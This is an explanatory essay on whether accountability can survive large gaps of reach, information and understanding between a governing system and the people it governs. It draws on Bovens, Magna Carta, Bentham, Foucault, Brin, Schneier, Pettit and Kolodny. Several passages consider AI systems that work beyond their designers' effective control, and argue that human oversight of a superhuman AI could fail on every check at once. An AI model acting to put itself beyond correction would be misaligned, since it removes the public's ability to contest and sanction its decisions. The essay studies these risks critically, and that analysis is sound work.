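# Asymmetry of Scale Between a Controlling System and the People It Governs, and Whether Accountability Can Survive It

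## What is an asymmetry of scale, and what does accountability require?

An asymmetry of scale is a large gap between a body that governs people and any one of the people it governs. The body may be a tax office, a social media company or an artificial intelligence. It may handle millions of cases while each person handles one, know far more about each person than they know about it, or reason through matters they could not follow. The problem is old, since kings and ministries have always been more powerful than any single subject, but software lets fewer people affect more lives at once. The question is whether the people governed can still make the body answer for what it does.

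Here, a "controlling system" is whatever makes and enforces decisions over a population, and "the governed" are the people subject to those decisions. The system may consist of officials working through software, as in a welfare office where a program assesses claims. It may also be a company, such as a platform that decides whose posts other people will read, or an AI system that governs in its own right. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates that last case from the others by asking who has effective control. If a program only applies rules that somebody wrote into it, it is a tool, and the people who put it in place hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of its designers and owners, then perhaps the system itself holds the power. Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT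 and Claude as fairly clear cases. That seems hasty, since the companies behind them can retrain or withdraw them. The test is still useful, because a person with a complaint needs to find whoever could have decided otherwise.

### Reach, sight and understanding

Reach is how many people and decisions a system handles at once. A bank can change its overdraft charge for every customer overnight, while each customer manages one account. Reach is close to what Lazar calls the concentration of power, which he measures separately from its degree (how much the powerful party can do to a person) and its scope (how much of that person's life it can touch). A system can have great reach but hardly any power over any one individual. In Lazar's example, somebody can nudge each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent, which may decide the election even though no single voter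 has much to complain about.

Sight is how much information the system has about the people it governs, compared with how much they have about it. An employer who uses software to monitor staff email can learn when each clerk starts work and what she writes to colleagues. The clerk may not know what the software looks for or who reads the results.

A gap in understanding can remain even when nothing is hidden. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster sees the same board and makes the same number of moves, but still cannot tell why he is losing. Understanding here means how complex a matter a party can reason through.

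These gaps call for different remedies. Extra staff at a complaints office would narrow a gap in reach, and disclosure would narrow a gap in sight. Neither would do much for the chess beginner, who needs advice from a stronger player and then has to trust that player. Governments already live with moderate gaps of this last kind. For example, central bankers understand monetary policy better than the legislators who oversee them. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a preprint on government by superhuman AI, that legislators with economists on their staff can still check whether inflation has met its target, understand the bankers' testimony and replace the leadership. Rost calls such a gap bounded, and calls it radical once the overseers can no longer judge the work for themselves.

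### What accountability is

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping, and the obligation was originally one that subjects owed their ruler. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes how the relation reversed, so that citizens now expect an account from the authorities. He complains that the word has meanwhile come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

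His own definition is deliberately narrow. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct, the forum may question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. It need not be the actor's superior, since courts judge ministers they did not appoint.

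The relation therefore has three parts: information, debate and sanction. The actor has to supply information about its tasks, procedures or results, and usually has to give reasons after a failure. In debate, the forum tests whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. A sanction is a consequence that the forum can impose. Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible, because otherwise a report to the forum commits the actor to nothing. He counts fines and resignations as consequences, but also a veto on the actor's decision, or bad publicity of the kind that helped to end the career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The forum may need somebody else to act. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

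Finding the actor can be harder than finding the forum. Many people handle a policy, and some leave before anyone learns that their idea was bad. Bovens, following earlier writers, calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole liable, or the official at the top, or every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it also requires the most information about who did what, which outsiders tend to lack.

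Lindberg, who counted well over 100 sub-types and usages of the word "accountability" in the literature, objects that defining it in terms of actors and forums obscures what distinguishes it from other limits on power. According to Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the only sanction Lindberg counts as part of accountability is the penalty for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On that view, an agency that frankly admitted a wrong would have done its duty even if nothing followed. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and wants sanctions for bad conduct as well as for failing to answer properly. Kun's stricter view looks right for people facing a much stronger party, because a frank admission alone leaves the agency free to repeat the wrong.

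Accountability also differs from transparency, responsiveness and control, which people confuse with it. A transparent agency may publish all its rules and figures without having to answer questions about them from anyone in particular. Publication can still have some effect. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online, and although Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on them, school principals increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public. A ministry that consults widely and adjusts its plans is responsive, but consultation comes before the decision and involves no judgement of what the ministry then does. Control is broader than accountability, since a parliament can direct an agency by giving orders or setting a budget, without requiring it to justify anything.

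Benevolence, the most tempting substitute for accountability, is not enough on Lazar's account. Good ends settle what power is for, but not how its holders use it or whether they are the right people to hold it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple developed the Bluetooth protocol on which contact-tracing apps depended. They chose a decentralised design, which favoured privacy but could not support the health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance. He is troubled that two companies made the choice for everybody, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. Some philosophers go further and object to domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. Some also add a publicity requirement, that those who authorise power be able to tell whether its holders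 use it rightly.

### Clause 61 of Magna Carta

All three parts of accountability appear together in Magna Carta, which King John of England granted in 1215 to the barons who opposed him. According to Magna Carta 800th's *The 25 Barons of Magna Carta*, the barons feared that he would go back on it as soon as he left Runnymede, and clause 61, the "security clause", was their answer.

The full procedure, as translated in the University of East Anglia's *Suffix A*, begins with the barons choosing twenty-five of their number. If the king or any of his officers wrongs anyone or breaks an article of the peace, and someone reports the offence to four of the twenty-five, those four go to the king, set out the wrong and demand that he put it right. If he is abroad, they go to his justiciar, the chief officer who stands in for him. If the wrong is not put right within forty days, the four refer the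 case to the rest, and the twenty-five, with "the commune of the whole land", may seize the king's castles, lands and possessions until he has made amends in their judgement. They must spare his person, his queen and his children, and once he has made amends they obey him as before. A majority of those present can decide, and the remaining members fill any vacancy. John also gave people permission in advance to swear to join the twenty-five against him.

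Kun matches this to the modern definition, with the twenty-five as the forum, the visit of the four as the questioning and discussion, and armed force as the sanction. The match is good for debate and very good for sanction, but weaker for information, because John did not undertake to report on his government or give reasons for his officers' actions. The barons were to learn of an offence from other people, most obviously the victim. This was workable for an offence such as a bailiff's seizure of land, which the victim would almost certainly notice, but it would work much less well for wrongs that their victims cannot recognise.

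### Contesting, auditing and hidden reasons

Clause 61 is a procedure for contesting. To contest is to challenge a decision or a rule before someone who can change it, usually starting from one person's grievance. An audit examines how a system behaves across many cases. The two can be entirely separate, as in the audit studies that researchers use to detect discrimination. In these studies, which Kun describes as the model for later audits of algorithms, two testers who are closely alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. The researchers repeat this with many pairs and landlords and compare the treatment. A tester whom a landlord turns away learns very little, since the flat may really have been taken. The pattern appears only when the results are combined, and the finished study does not get any refused tenant a flat.

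Lazar lists two separate demands on anyone who governs. Those subject to a decision should be able to contest it, and somebody should review the conduct of those in power and be able to dismiss them for persistent misconduct. Existing institutions divide these tasks in a similar way. In Bovens's account, courts apply detailed legal standards to conduct, while audit offices and inspectors regularly scrutinize it but often have to leave enforcement to others.

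Both kinds of check need access to reasons, and reasons can be out of reach in two ways. Reasons are opaque when they are hidden or hard to extract, though a person could follow them if someone laid them out. They are incomprehensible when no person could follow them even with full access. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its reasoning is inaccessible because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. Rost's only example of incomprehensibility is a possible future AI whose advantage in governing would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform.

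The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys made a related distinction in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could never know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run too fast and too long for any person or group to check every step. His category appears to be wider than Rost's. Each step of a flood forecast may be ordinary arithmetic, and a hydrologist may understand why the model predicts a flood without having checked a billion multiplications. The calculation is essentially opaque to her, but the reasons for the forecast are comprehensible. A court order can in principle end the secrecy around COMPAS, but it cannot enable a judge to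 follow reasons that no human can follow.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits system makes 2,000,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, so it wrongs 20,000 people. Each of them sees only their own decision. An appeals body can hear 5,000 cases a year, and it correctly decides every case it hears. Which part of accountability fails first?

If claimants cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one, accountability fails at the information stage, before debate begins. Those who appeal are then in effect a random draw from everyone who received a decision, and only about 50 of 5,000 appeals will concern real errors. The appeals body will correct 0.25% of the year's errors, and the agency can truthfully announce that 99% of appeals confirmed its decisions. The body has room for only a quarter of the people with a good case, but capacity is not the main problem, because quadrupling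 it would raise the number of corrected errors to only about 200. No sanction will follow, because the forum has seen nothing that calls for one.

How far this holds depends on how obvious the errors are. If the system stops a payment because it has the wrong date of birth, the claimant will probably notice. With enough such claimants, the hearings fill up with good cases and debate becomes the bottleneck after all. The appeals body corrects somewhere between 50 and 5,000 errors, depending on how much each claimant can see.

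An inspector who audited 2,000 decisions chosen at random, and checked them properly, would expect to find about 20 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.4% with 95% confidence. If most of the errors came from one rule, such as a formula that mishandles irregular wages, the inspector would have a good chance of spotting it, and changing the formula would spare thousands of people the same error the following year. But the audit would identify only about 20 of the 20,000 people the system wronged this year. The others would still need to contest their decisions, or the agency would have to go back and look for them. All of this assumes that the inspector and the appeals body can understand the system's reasons once they have them. If they cannot, debate fails no matter how many cases they review.

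On a larger scale, the same structure is a reason to count the problem among catastrophic risks. An error or abuse by a controlling system with enough reach may be very large, affect everyone and be impossible to correct. When a thousand local offices make different mistakes, people in one district can see that the next does better, but a single system makes the same mistake everywhere and leaves nothing to compare it with. Correction requires someone who can notice the fault, stop the system and run things without it. In ordinary institutions the checks fail separately. Rost points out that a central bank may be secretive and still have to testify to a legislature that can replace its leaders. He argues that under a radical gap the checks fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. This argument is conceptual, and no government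 by a superhuman AI exists on which to test it. The invented agency has courts, newspapers and a parliament outside it. If a system also decided what the courts and newspapers could find out, its errors would spread to the institutions people now use to correct them.

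## How does seeing more become power, and would watching back undo it?

Extensive knowledge about people becomes power over them in steps. Officials or companies record facts about each person in a searchable form. They use the records to predict what people will do, and they treat each person according to the prediction. Once people know about this, many change their behaviour before anyone has acted against them, so the officials or companies get obedience without having to enforce it.

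### Records, prediction and treatment

Officials used detailed records to control people long before computers. Foucault (1995), in *Discipline & Punish*, a history of the prison first published in French in 1975, describes the orders for a plague town at the end of the seventeenth century. Officials locked every family in its house. Each day the syndic, who had charge of a street, called the residents to their windows by name and asked what had become of anyone who failed to appear. He reported to the intendant of the quarter, who reported to the magistrates. Officials kept a register of everyone's name, age and sex, and added deaths, illnesses and complaints as the reports came in. Foucault contrasts this with the treatment of lepers, whom towns simply drove out. To do that, a town only needed to know who had leprosy.

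In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott calls a population "legible" when an official can find out what he needs from a desk, without asking the neighbours. States achieved this by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which made it much easier to tax and conscript people. Official records omit anything they have no category for, and much of the book is about the disasters that followed when planners treated those records as a complete description of real communities.

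Records of past behaviour also help predict future behaviour. Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that internet companies collect far more data than their services need, turn it into predictions, and sell these to businesses that want to influence what people do. The companies know far more about their users than their users know about them. Cory Doctorow and other critics reply that she believes too much of what the companies tell advertisers about their own powers. They have a point, but a prediction does not have to be very good to matter, because a lender who guesses only slightly better than chance can still refuse many people.

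*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) argues that a dictator who cannot tell his opponents from his supporters has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by spending on public services. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems, using counties that had not yet acquired them as the baseline. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed in parallel, which may not hold if the authorities installed the systems first where they expected unrest. Still, expected unrest alone is hard to reconcile with the fall in public goods, since a nervous government might be expected to spend more on pacifying people.

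Facial recognition has had a similar use. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists combined Chinese procurement contracts with reports of local unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the weather, because people protest more on fine days. In places that had already bought more of the technology, fine weather produced less unrest than it did elsewhere. The firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers. The main weakness is that the unrest data come from news reports. A local government that is good at preventing protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news, which would make the technology look more effective than it was.

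### The panopticon

The classic model of the last step, in which people restrain themselves, is the prison Bentham described in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters he wrote from Russia in 1787. He adapted the design from a plan of his brother's. The building is circular, with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through and makes the prisoner visible from the lodge. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and partitions inside it keep stray light from revealing whether anyone is there. Walls between the cells prevent the prisoners from seeing one another.

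Bentham thought that, ideally, somebody would watch every prisoner at every instant. Because this was impossible, he wanted each prisoner always to believe that somebody might be watching. A version of his prison with four storeys of cells would hold 192 people. An inspector who never slept and looked at one prisoner at a time could watch each of them for seven and a half minutes a day, so the prison had to rely on that belief for the rest of the day.

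Bentham did not expect prisoners to keep believing they were watched unless real inspection took place. A prisoner would try a small offence, then a larger one if nothing happened, and would soon learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". So Bentham wanted the head keeper to live in the lodge with as large a family as possible. With nothing else to look at, the family would watch the cells as people in towns look out of the window. Only one of them would need a salary.

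Foucault made the uncertainty the centre of his account. He called power in the panopticon "visible and unverifiable" because the prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking at him. The prisoner therefore enforces the rules on himself, and it hardly matters who sits in the tower or why. Foucault based this account on Bentham's plans, not on observing prisoners, so it describes how the design ought to work. Bentham's own remark about prisoners who test the inspection suggests that the effect fades when offences never have consequences.

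Gehring, in *The Inverted Eye. Panopticon and Panopticism, Revisited*, argues that Foucault presented the Panopticon as a diagram of a mechanism of power, and that many readers have misread his chapter by concentrating on the prisoner's psychology and on visibility. On Gehring's reading, the walls between the cells are as important as the windows. Bentham himself recognized the importance of the walls, writing that overpowering a guard takes joint action, which people who have never seen one another cannot plan.

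There is evidence of self-restraint outside prisons. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped immediately after the disclosures, although nobody had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia, and a rising trend became a falling one. Penney also tracked less sensitive articles to check whether traffic was declining generally. Fear of surveillance is a plausible explanation for the drop, but it remains an inference because page views don't show who stopped reading or why.

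Bentham designed his prison to work despite the keeper's limited attention, a limit that software largely removes. Under a programme called Tempora, the British agency GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables, stored everything that passed through them for several days, and used search algorithms to choose what to keep for longer, so no one had to decide in advance whom to watch. Unlike a prisoner who could hope that the keeper was asleep, people whose messages crossed those cables could hope only that no search would pick them out, then or later. This surveillance can harm groups even when they have nothing to hide, since activists may not discuss their disagreements frankly if they think the police are listening.

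### Who watches the inspector?

Bentham knew that the panopticon, a prison run from a central lodge, would give the head keeper a great deal of power, but he claimed that the design also solved the problem of who guards the guards. In an ordinary jail, a prisoner mistreated by a warder had little chance of telling the head keeper. In the panopticon, the head keeper could see the warders as easily as the prisoners, and magistrates could check on him. A magistrate visiting a conventional prison of nine hundred cells had to open them one by one, which gave the staff time to tidy the worst cells and threaten their inmates. From the lodge he would see everything at once, and Bentham reckoned that inspecting Newgate, if it were rebuilt on this plan, would take a quarter of an hour.

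Bentham put the public above the magistrates. The doors were to stand open to anyone, and he called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". He did not mind whether they came to see a relative or merely out of curiosity. They would be extra inspectors as long as the keeper did his duty, and witnesses and judges if he failed in it.

This is a real check, but a narrow one, because the visitors look at the prison from the keeper's side. They would notice a prisoner in chains, but they would be much less likely to notice that the keeper was overcharging for food, or that a rule was unfair, unless a prisoner told them. In a footnote, Bentham allows that a rail might keep visitors at a distance from the cells, and that in some cases the prison might forbid all conversation between them and the prisoners. Visitors could then not question the people who knew most about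 the keeper's conduct. The visitors would also add to the surveillance of the prisoners. Foucault points out that each additional observer gives an inmate another reason to fear being caught.

Bentham's later plan for government fixed much of this. According to Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, the government's repeated failure to adopt the panopticon helped convince Bentham that it was irredeemably corrupt. In his unfinished *Constitutional Code*, he placed officials under the scrutiny of what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. This informal body consisted of anyone in the world, citizen or not, who took an interest in what officials did, whether by attending debates, holding meetings or writing for newspapers. Its only immediate weapon was publicity. The state was not to ban or tax political discussion, and officials had a legal duty to produce the information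 the public needed to judge them. The electors could then remove them from office.

Here we have all the parts of accountability, and the prison's arrangement is roughly reversed. Officials are visible, and the people watching them are free to talk to one another. Bentham made an exception for national security, but he wanted independent scrutiny of that exception so that officials could not use it as an excuse to silence critics.

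That exception has turned out to be large. Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote in *Economy and Society* that bureaucracies try to increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. He called the "official secret" the specific invention of bureaucracy. He granted that diplomacy and war need some secrecy, but argued that officials keep secrets well beyond what those purposes require and prefer a poorly informed parliament because it is weak. This follows from his view of officials as an interest group. *Max Weber*, a guide to his writing on bureaucracy, explains that he attacked the Prussian administration's claim to be a neutral servant of society and held that every bureaucracy has its own interests.

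Bureaucracy also creates records that can be used to expose it. An office works through files and keeps copies of what it sends and receives. The files it uses to learn about citizens can also show a court what the office did, if the court can get them. Much of the dispute about official secrecy is therefore about who may read these files.

### Watching back

An obvious remedy for one-sided surveillance is to make it mutual. Brin, a science-fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, calls this "reciprocal transparency" in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He argues that the public should be able to watch police stations if the police train cameras on the public, and that people should know who buys their data if credit bureaus sell it. He expects cheap surveillance to spread whatever the law says, and thinks privacy rules would leave governments and the rich still watching while everyone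 else lost the ability to watch them. The inventor Steve Mann coined the word "sousveillance", from the French for "below", to describe a similar practice, in which ordinary people use small cameras they carry or wear to record those in authority.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the proposal overlooks how unequal the two sides are. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier, 2008), he gives the example of a police officer who demands someone's identification. With the name, the officer can search databases, open a record, or put the person on a secret watch list. The person may ask for the officer's name in return but can do nothing comparable with it. Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth.

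He offers this as an image, but numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose the value of information to a party is *I*^*p*, where *I* is the amount of information and *p* is the party's existing power, and that the officer has a *p* of 3 and the driver a *p* of 1. If each learns two units about the other, the information is worth 8 to the officer and 2 to the driver. If each then learns two more, it is worth 64 to the officer and 4 to the driver. The gap grows from 6 to 60 even though both sides disclose the same amount.

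The formula leaves out whether a court can act on a recording, as one of Schneier's own cases shows. In 2005, New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting that a surveillance camera had filmed. Crespo claimed that Detective Christopher Perino had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. Perino denied under oath that he had ever questioned him, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, the prosecution offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and Perino faced an indictment for perjury. Crespo had almost no power over a detective, so by the formula his recording should have been worth very little. It helped him because a court could act on it against either of them.

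Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* builds its reply on much the same point. He accepts that the powerful gain more from information, but says that free societies have long dealt with this by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against management. People who are individually weak can join organisations that pool their influence and use information on their behalf. He adds that secrecy makes Schneier's problem worse, since the powerful gain most from facts that only they have. He also says that police officers regularly arrest people for filming them and that judges throw the arrests out "every time".

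"Every time" is too strong, and throwing out an arrest is only part of what accountability requires. In 2014 Ramsey Orta filmed a police officer on Staten Island choking Eric Garner, who died. Millions of people saw the video, but a grand jury declined to indict the officer, and the police department did not dismiss him until 2019. By then Orta had gone to prison on separate weapons and drug charges. The public saw as much as Brin could ask for, yet the sanction took five years and was milder than many viewers thought the video justified.

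Police body cameras provide broader but less direct evidence. In an experiment in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013, complaints against officers and the use of force both fell after officers began to wear cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock ran a much larger randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., and reported in 2019 that they detected no effect on either. The larger trial deserves more weight, but it does not refute Mann, because the police hold body-camera footage. Crespo's recording helped him partly because the detective did not know it existed and could not get rid of it.

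Publicity can also fail because nobody cares enough. McCluskey writes in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* that most of the corruption he knows of resembles campaign contributions that reward politicians for restricting sugar imports. Everyone can find out about these contributions, but they continue because each person who pays more for sugar loses too little to change their vote. The same would be true of any controlling system that took a small amount from each of many people. Each person would have as little to complain about as the nudged voters in Lazar's example.

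It is also hard to know whether the stronger side has disclosed everything. Boing Boing (2008) mentions that the very rich in Britain filed their taxes through a separate high-security system, whose existence had become public only the previous December, and asks why they would not also get a separate system of disclosure. PRISM, an American programme for tapping electronic communications, raises the same doubt. Econlib used it to defend Brin's idea, saying that in a transparent society people would know how agencies used their information and could punish abuses. That may be so, but the public learned about PRISM from a leak. The agency could watch people without their knowledge, and they had no comparable way of watching the agency.

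Watching back therefore works best when the conduct happens in front of the person affected and a forum is willing to act on the evidence. A beating or an improper interrogation meets the first condition, but officials choose names for a secret watch list out of sight of the people listed, so giving everyone a camera would not expose those choices.

### Limiting what the stronger side may collect

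Schneier would instead treat government and ordinary people differently. He argues that making government more open is generally good because it narrows the gap in power, while making ordinary people more open widens it. He would put cameras in interrogation rooms and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but would not allow programmes that monitor everyone without a warrant or probable cause.

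Some law already takes this approach. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection regulation has required organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned companies and governments from building facial-recognition databases by gathering images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban interrupts the mechanism at its first step, before there is a record that anyone could use to make predictions.

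Limiting collection has an advantage over restricting use, because it leaves less for a later government or a thief to misuse. If an agency stores everybody's messages under strict rules about who can search them, the next government will inherit the messages and can change the rules. Republican philosophers would also object to the archive because its holder could use it against people at will.

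Brin does not believe that such limits will hold. Somebody has to decide who counts as powerful enough to be watched, he says, and the powerful will make that decision and exploit every exception. He challenges Schneier to name one time when elites let themselves be blinded. That asks too much, because a limit can be useful without blinding anyone completely. Courts that exclude illegally obtained evidence do not end illegal searches, but they make them less worthwhile. Brin's argument about enforcement is stronger. A rule against collecting data is worth little unless somebody outside the agency can check whether the agency obeys it, and Tempora ran in secret until Snowden disclosed it. Limits on collection therefore depend on some watching back, although an inspector with legal powers can do this instead of millions of people with cameras.

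Limits also have disadvantages for the people they protect. A benefits office that does not know a claimant's income cannot pay her the right amount. An agency that holds no data on ethnicity is harder to audit for discrimination, because the auditor cannot compare how it treats different groups. The plague magistrates' register was oppressive, but it also recorded which houses had sick people in them. A sensible limit would let the office use the income figure to pay the benefit, keep the figure from the police, and require its deletion once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Such a rule is fairly easy to write, but the claimant cannot tell whether the office has obeyed it, because she cannot see whether a police database holds a copy of the figure.

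## Is power that cannot be checked wrong even when it is used well?

Suppose the benefits office obeys its rule and uses the claimant's income figure only to pay her. If freedom means that nobody interferes with her, she is as free as before. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, argue that she is less free if nothing could have stopped the office from misusing the figure, because she depended on its goodwill the whole time.

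### The kindly master

The Romans held that even a slave with a kind master was unfree. Pettit builds his theory of freedom on that case in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He compares his theory with that of Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who defined freedom as the absence of interference. Berlin pictured a choice as a set of doors, all of which must be open, including the ones a person has no wish to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door whenever he liked. The kind master shuts no doors, but the slave goes through them only because the master lets him. On this view, the slave is unfree even if the master wishes he did not have this power.

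In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit argued that Berlin's own reasoning leads to this conclusion. If a prisoner cannot free himself by changing what he wants, a slave should not be able to free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone. Anyone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second has to explain the difference.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. An employer who could sack a clerk for her political opinions dominates her in her choice of what to say, even if he would never do so.

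Nobody could remove every power that people have to annoy one another, so Pettit needs a threshold. He asks society to protect only the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs, and proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People pass when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, not on whether they feel it, a timid person with secure rights passes and a slave fails, however defiant. The test allows some people to own luxuries such as yachts, and it does not always require a law, because the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

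Surveillance is a harder case than slavery because watching someone does not by itself remove or alter any of her options. A statistician with anonymous records may know a great deal about a population but be unable to interfere with anyone in it. Surveillance becomes domination when the watcher can also act on what he sees, as an officer can when he adds a name to a secret list. On Pettit's view, a person subject to this power is less free even if she learns of it only years later. GCHQ's store of intercepted messages would therefore reduce the freedom of people whose messages no analyst ever opened, provided that an analyst could have opened them and acted on them at will. It would also reduce the freedom of Wikipedia readers who kept reading about terrorism after Snowden's disclosures as much as that of readers who stopped.

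Companies can hold power of this kind too. *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* (2022) argues that ordinary people have to submit to corporate surveillance on terms that corporations set without any control. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ads on a shared device will spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave flattering a master. The comparison goes too far, since a spoiled surprise would hardly make anyone defer to an advertiser. Hamilton's political examples are better. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some content on X, and people in Turkey could not hold him accountable for it.

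### Is the complaint really about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans are mistaken about what makes slavery wrong. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that each person has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can stand beneath others because they have power over her, because they have more influence than she does over third parties, or because people show them more respect for no good reason. Kolodny objects to such relations only when nothing tempers them. It helps, for example, if the inequality is brief, easy to escape, or confined to one part of life.

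He also argues that the republican complaint applies too widely. Any group of neighbours could get together and overpower a person, so if the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, everyone dominates everyone. Pettit replies that you are dominated only if an agent who already exists can interfere with you now, not if some agent might later come to have power over you. In his example, you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you as a group if each of them knows that the others would back him up if he told you to get out. If none of them knows this, they have the means to throw you out but do not yet have power over you. This seems right, though it has the odd result that you could lose some freedom just because the racists talked to each other and learned that they would back each other up.

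Kolodny's other objection concerns the remedy. If the people as a whole can check the state, they would seem to have unchecked power over each individual. Pettit answers that the people are more like a team with a few ready-made plans than like a corporation that can decide to do anything. Drivers collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no collective plan for attacking cyclists. The answer works for juries and court challenges but is less convincing for elections, because voting is one of the ready-made plans and a majority can use it to elect a party that has promised to persecute a minority. Pettit would presumably rely on the courts and the constitution to prevent this, so his answer depends heavily on how well they can restrain a majority.

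The dispute matters in practice when the powerful mean well. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny, power makes someone inferior only if it registers with the people involved, for instance because the stronger party uses or welcomes it or the weaker party shows fear. On this view, Nora would have no complaint if Torvald regretted his power and refused to use it, even if the law stayed the same. She could also end her subordination herself through defiance, and might be partly to blame if she did not. A perfectly secret archive of everyone's messages would presumably not make anyone inferior either.

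Kolodny has a partial defence, because he expects more than goodwill from officials. They must use their power for impersonal reasons and be answerable to citizens, and citizens should normally have equal influence over them. Pettit replies that officials might meet these conditions voluntarily, with no constitution forcing them to, which would leave citizens in Nora's position. Pettit's argument is stronger, at least for anyone interested in accountability, because officials who can decline a sanction are barely constrained by it.

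### Can a machine be a master?

If an AI system set the benefit rules and decided the claims, and nobody could overrule it, Kolodny's complaint would not apply to the system itself. He holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, and that ranking a person beneath a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". He can still object to the state because its officials are people, but there may be nobody behind an AI ruler. On this view, replacing a minister with a machine that no one controls would end the inferiority.

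Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Hamilton discusses, that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, and that they remove the influence of an official's pride or hunger. But they require that citizens have equal influence over whoever deploys the algorithm, so that it does not just transmit its creators' will. Without some such condition, a claimant who loses her income to a machine that cannot be corrected gains very little from having no human superior. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself. He thinks it matters less than inferiority, but for this claimant it seems to be most of the problem.

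Pettit's theory extends to machines more easily. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He has in mind town councils and teams of lifeguards, and nothing in the definition requires a brain. But he also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, as the café example shows. A program that applies a fixed formula to wages does not represent its own ability to cut someone off, so it does not dominate anyone, though the ministers who can rewrite the formula do. A system that predicted how people would respond to losing their benefits, and took this into account when deciding what to do to them, would seem to meet both conditions. It is hard to believe that awareness requires consciousness, because the claimant's freedom would then depend on whether the machine has experiences,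 and her position is the same either way.

That leaves systems that have great power but no representation of it. On Pettit's view, people subject to such a system may still have someone to complain to, because not every injustice has an offender. A new technology can make a worker's skills useless without anyone having wronged him, but he has a complaint against the state if it could help and does not. A claimant could likewise complain to anyone able to repair or replace the machine, but she would have no one to complain to if nobody could do either.

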